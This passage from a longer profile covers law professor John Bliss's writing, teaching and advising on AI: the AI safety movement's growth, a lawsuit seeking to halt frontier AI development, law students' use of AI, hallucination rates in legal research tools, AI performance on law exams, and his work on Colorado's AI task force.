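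He recommends that the community diversify and adapt as it grows, while keeping a core of advocates who hold firmly to the method. He leaves open how far it should expand and doesn't explain how the core would deal with a larger membership that disagreed with it. New members might, for example, care more about losing their jobs to AI than about extinction. The advocates would have to answer to these living people, who might well tell them to work on something else.

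## What has Bliss written, taught and advised on AI since then?

After *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss widened his study from the lawyers to the whole AI safety movement. He also began studying how AI is changing the work and training of ordinary lawyers, which is the subject of much of his published work on AI.

### From the lawyers to the movement

Bliss wrote "From Fringe to Frontlines: The Evolution of the AI Safety Movement", a chapter in *Contemporary Social Movements* (2026), edited by McAdam, Moss and Snow. The book surveys 33 movements for university students in 256 pages, so each chapter has room for only a short history. The editors wanted each contributor to describe where a movement came from, what it wants and why it matters now, and they preferred clear description to new theory. Bliss's chapter comes between one on opposition to vaccines and one on progressive religious movements.

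Appearing in such a book alongside Black Lives Matter and the climate strikes is a sign of recognition for AI safety, but it does not show that the movement is as large as those two. In November 2025 Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described a movement that had mostly worked behind the scenes. Some activists wanted to seek broad public support, as climate campaigners had, while others disagreed. OpenAI had just locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, and two protest groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, condemned violence in statements. The following March, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. In 2024 Bliss had left open how far the careful, doubting advocates he studied should expand, and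 by 2026 the movement was debating that question in public.

Bliss has changed the title of his book on the AI safety movement. His December 2024 CV listed it as *Against Extinction: The Rising AI Safety Movement and the Future of Humanity*. By April 2025 he was using the title *The Maybe?! Movement: AI and the Politics of Deep Uncertainty* for a talk at a roundtable on AI safety law in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. His July 2026 CV from the University of Denver Sturm College of Law lists the book under the newer title, due in 2027.

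In the abstract of *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss expected the advocates to pursue "more direct and high-profile legal interventions" as their numbers grew. In 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits made an unusually direct one when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

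The suit is only a partial test of what Bliss expected. Public Citizen is a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, so the case is not simply a sign that the existential advocates have grown bolder. It does show that lawyers can bring the danger before a court without waiting for a catastrophe, by arguing that the companies' present conduct is already wrongful. A judge may not accept that argument, but the public could still learn about the danger from the suit, a benefit that members of the Legal Priorities Project saw even in lost cases. A clear defeat could also make the next such case harder to bring.

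### Teaching law students to use AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following April Bliss was giving talks on how law teachers should respond. That work became an article. *Teaching Law in the Age of Generative AI* (Bliss, 2024) combines a survey of his own students, a national survey of law faculty, an overview of AI in the legal profession and lessons from teachers in other fields. The students had taken his first-year property course, in which he had them use AI for some assignments. Bliss told Walters in a February 2024 interview for Harvard's Center on the Legal Profession that about 150 faculty members had responded to the national survey.

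The students were at first in awe of AI, because it seemed to know all the law and wrote polished answers to their assignments. After using it for a while, they noticed that it made mistakes, cited the wrong sources and missed the strongest arguments. By late in the semester, most had settled somewhere between awe and disappointment. They used AI, which one student called "another brain", to brainstorm, find counterarguments and get past a blank page.

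The faculty knew less about the leading tools than the students did. They supported teaching students to use AI and to judge its risks, but most, including many who felt strongly about this, said they were poorly informed and didn't know how to begin. They also worried that students would rely on AI instead of learning the law, and would use it on take-home work when told not to. Bliss thought the worry about take-home work was quite valid. He warned that tying an exam closely to the teacher's own course, which some teachers believed would protect it, could backfire. Researchers had given an AI model an instructor's teaching notes, and it had produced answers worth an A- or an A.

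On the first worry, Bliss sided mostly with the students, who said that AI helped them understand legal doctrine. He found that they went back and forth with it to improve on its first answer. He compared this to an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart writes notes on the sole of his shoe to cheat on a history exam, then finds he doesn't need them because writing them has taught him the material.

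The comparison works only if students do the equivalent of writing the notes. Bart had to pick out the facts himself, but a student can ask AI to do it. Bliss recognised this and said students learn most when teachers encourage them to refine their questions and check the answers carefully. But his evidence was his own students' reports on a course he had designed, and people who feel they have understood something are often wrong. Comparing their later exam results with those of students who had worked without AI would have provided better evidence.

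The matter is still unsettled. In 2026 a key score fell on the American bar exam, which graduates must normally pass to practise law. Derek Muller, a Notre Dame law professor who follows the exam, told Reuters that people would probably blame students' reliance on AI, according to an extract on TaxProf Blog. He said students who take shortcuts with AI may not gain the basic knowledge they need, but that it was too early to tell. Another possible cause was that law schools give extra time on tests more readily than bar examiners do.

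Bliss recommended that law schools start teaching with AI at once, in ways that vary by course, and accepted that there are good reasons to limit it on some assignments. He suggested exercises in which students check research produced by AI, build their own AI tutors and debate partners, and role-play with chatbots in class. The survey reflects conditions in 2023, when many teachers had barely used these tools. His later work on the subject includes a forthcoming handbook chapter whose subtitle calls for a "human-centric hybrid" in legal education.

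### What AI might do for lawyers and their clients

Walters asked Bliss what he hoped for and feared from AI, and Bliss put access to justice first. Many people with legal problems can't afford a lawyer. AI could help them by making lawyers more efficient or by giving them help without a lawyer. He also hoped it would take over repetitive tasks and leave lawyers with more interesting work, which might make them happier.

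Bliss worried that AI might lead to poor legal services and spread misinformation and bias, and he did not dismiss "catastrophic and existential threats". That same day, a student had told him that AI was developing too fast and that the people controlling it didn't represent society's interests very well. Bliss said he understood. He said his own feelings ranged widely between hope and despair, but he was concentrating mainly on how lawyers could use the technology well.

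He also took seriously the possibility that AI would one day do all of a lawyer's work. This might widen access to justice further, but he thought something would be lost. He said a lawyer is "more than a legal advice dispenser", because a lawyer is also a moral agent who represents the legal system and connects clients with their rights.

This argument is hard to reconcile with parts of his earlier research. Many of the firm-bound students in *Divided Selves* expected to keep their convictions out of their work. If lawyers behave that way, clients lose less by switching to AI. The argument is stronger for the kind of lawyer Bliss wants law schools to produce. It is also stronger for clients who can choose between a human lawyer and AI than for those who would otherwise have no help.

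### Invented cases

Lawyers at the time worried most about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. In law these are often court decisions that don't exist. Bliss had helped found the Oak Academy for AI in the Legal Profession, a non-profit that taught lawyers about the latest tools. He thought the discussion was badly out of date and told Walters that many of the lawyers' fears were unfounded. A widely shared study had found a very high rate of hallucinations, but it had tested GPT-3.5, which was already a year old. He said GPT-4 did much better. He also noted that the makers of Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, claimed it was free of hallucinations, and that Westlaw's rival product, CoCounsel, gave real citations.

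He was right that newer models made fewer such errors, but the companies' assurances proved unreliable. Later in 2024 Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reported that specialised legal tools hallucinated on at least one question in six. In an earlier study, general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58 to 82 per cent of legal questions. The specialised tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents and then uses them to write an answer. This reduces hallucinations but doesn't prevent them, because the model can still misread a real case or cite it for a point it doesn't support. The peer-reviewed version of the Stanford study put the rate for Lexis+ AI at 17 per cent, according to AI World (2026).

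Those figures describe old versions of the products, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) pointed out. But the same article reported that in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. By February 2026 observers had documented nearly 1,000 cases in which lawyers or people representing themselves had submitted AI-invented material to courts, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). This total shows that many people still don't check AI output, but it can't show how often the tools fail, since nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

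Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz, a University of Minnesota law professor who taught at the Oak Academy, and colleagues. Law students did six legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. According to AI World's summary, productivity rose by 38 to 140 per cent on five of the tasks. Students with the retrieval tool made about as many hallucination errors as those with no AI, while o1-preview deepened students' analysis but introduced new errors. This supports Bliss's hope that AI would make lawyers more efficient. The trial did not examine whether lawyers would use the time saved to charge less or to take on people they used to turn away, and the benefit to clients depends on that.

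### Keeping track of what AI can do

Bliss began a blog in December 2023 to follow research of this kind. In his December 2024 CV, he listed nine posts, including "Anti-Hype", "Lawyers Replaced in Contract Review?" and "Hallucinating About Legal AI Hallucinations". He wrote the last two with Johanna Schandera: "From Fiction to Fact: Progress on Legal Hallucinations" in August 2024 and "The Fuzzy Evidence of Law's AI Revolution" that November. He still runs the blog, according to his faculty profile.

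He wanted to correct both people who overrated AI and people who underrated it. In the interview with Walters, he gave the example of the well-known claim that GPT-4 had outscored 90 per cent of people taking the bar exam. Eric Martínez, another teacher at the Oak Academy, found that the comparison seemed to rest on a February sitting, when many takers have already failed the exam. Compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 60th percentile overall and below the 50th on the essays.

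Bliss had also written a post on whether AI was quickly approaching "legal AGI", a system that could do legal work in general as well as a person. He told Walters this was possible, but that it was also very plausible that progress would soon slow.

In February 2024, Bliss reported in the title of a post that a model had reached a B+ on unassisted first drafts of law exam answers. The next year, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. GPT-5.5 did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, when they repeated the test in 2026.

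This apparent plateau, as the researchers called it, is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving at law. They acknowledged that the sample was small and the result might be noise, in a passage reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They also traced o3's second-worst grade to human error. Its worst grade, in administrative law, arose because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a leading case on how far courts should defer to government agencies, after the model's training data ended. Apart from those two grades, o3 was already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a better model to score higher. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5.

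Julian Nyarko, the Stanford professor who took the same Berkeley doctorate as Bliss, ran a harder comparison, between AI and the law professors who set the exams. Law professors judged answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred AI's to those of other law professors, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*. Written answers are only part of legal work, and the study did not test whether AI can question a witness or calm a frightened client. But the slowdown that Bliss thought plausible in early 2024 did not come soon enough to keep AI's written answers below expert level.

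### Advising Colorado and teaching AI safety

Bliss was also an appointed member of the Colorado Senate AI Impact Task Force in 2024 and 2025. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature asked the task force, which included lawmakers and outside members, to recommend ways to protect consumers and workers from such systems. In its February 2025 report, the group agreed on some changes to the law but remained firmly divided on others. Bliss's CV and faculty profile list his membership but don't give his own views.

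The Colorado law deals with harms AI can do now, which the advocates in *Existential Advocacy* mostly ranked below extinction. Bliss's teaching covers both kinds of danger. His faculty profile at the University of Denver Sturm College of Law lists one course on what AI means for the legal profession's future and another called "AI Safety: Law, Policy, and Practice". Since 2025 he has also co-chaired the law school's task force on AI.
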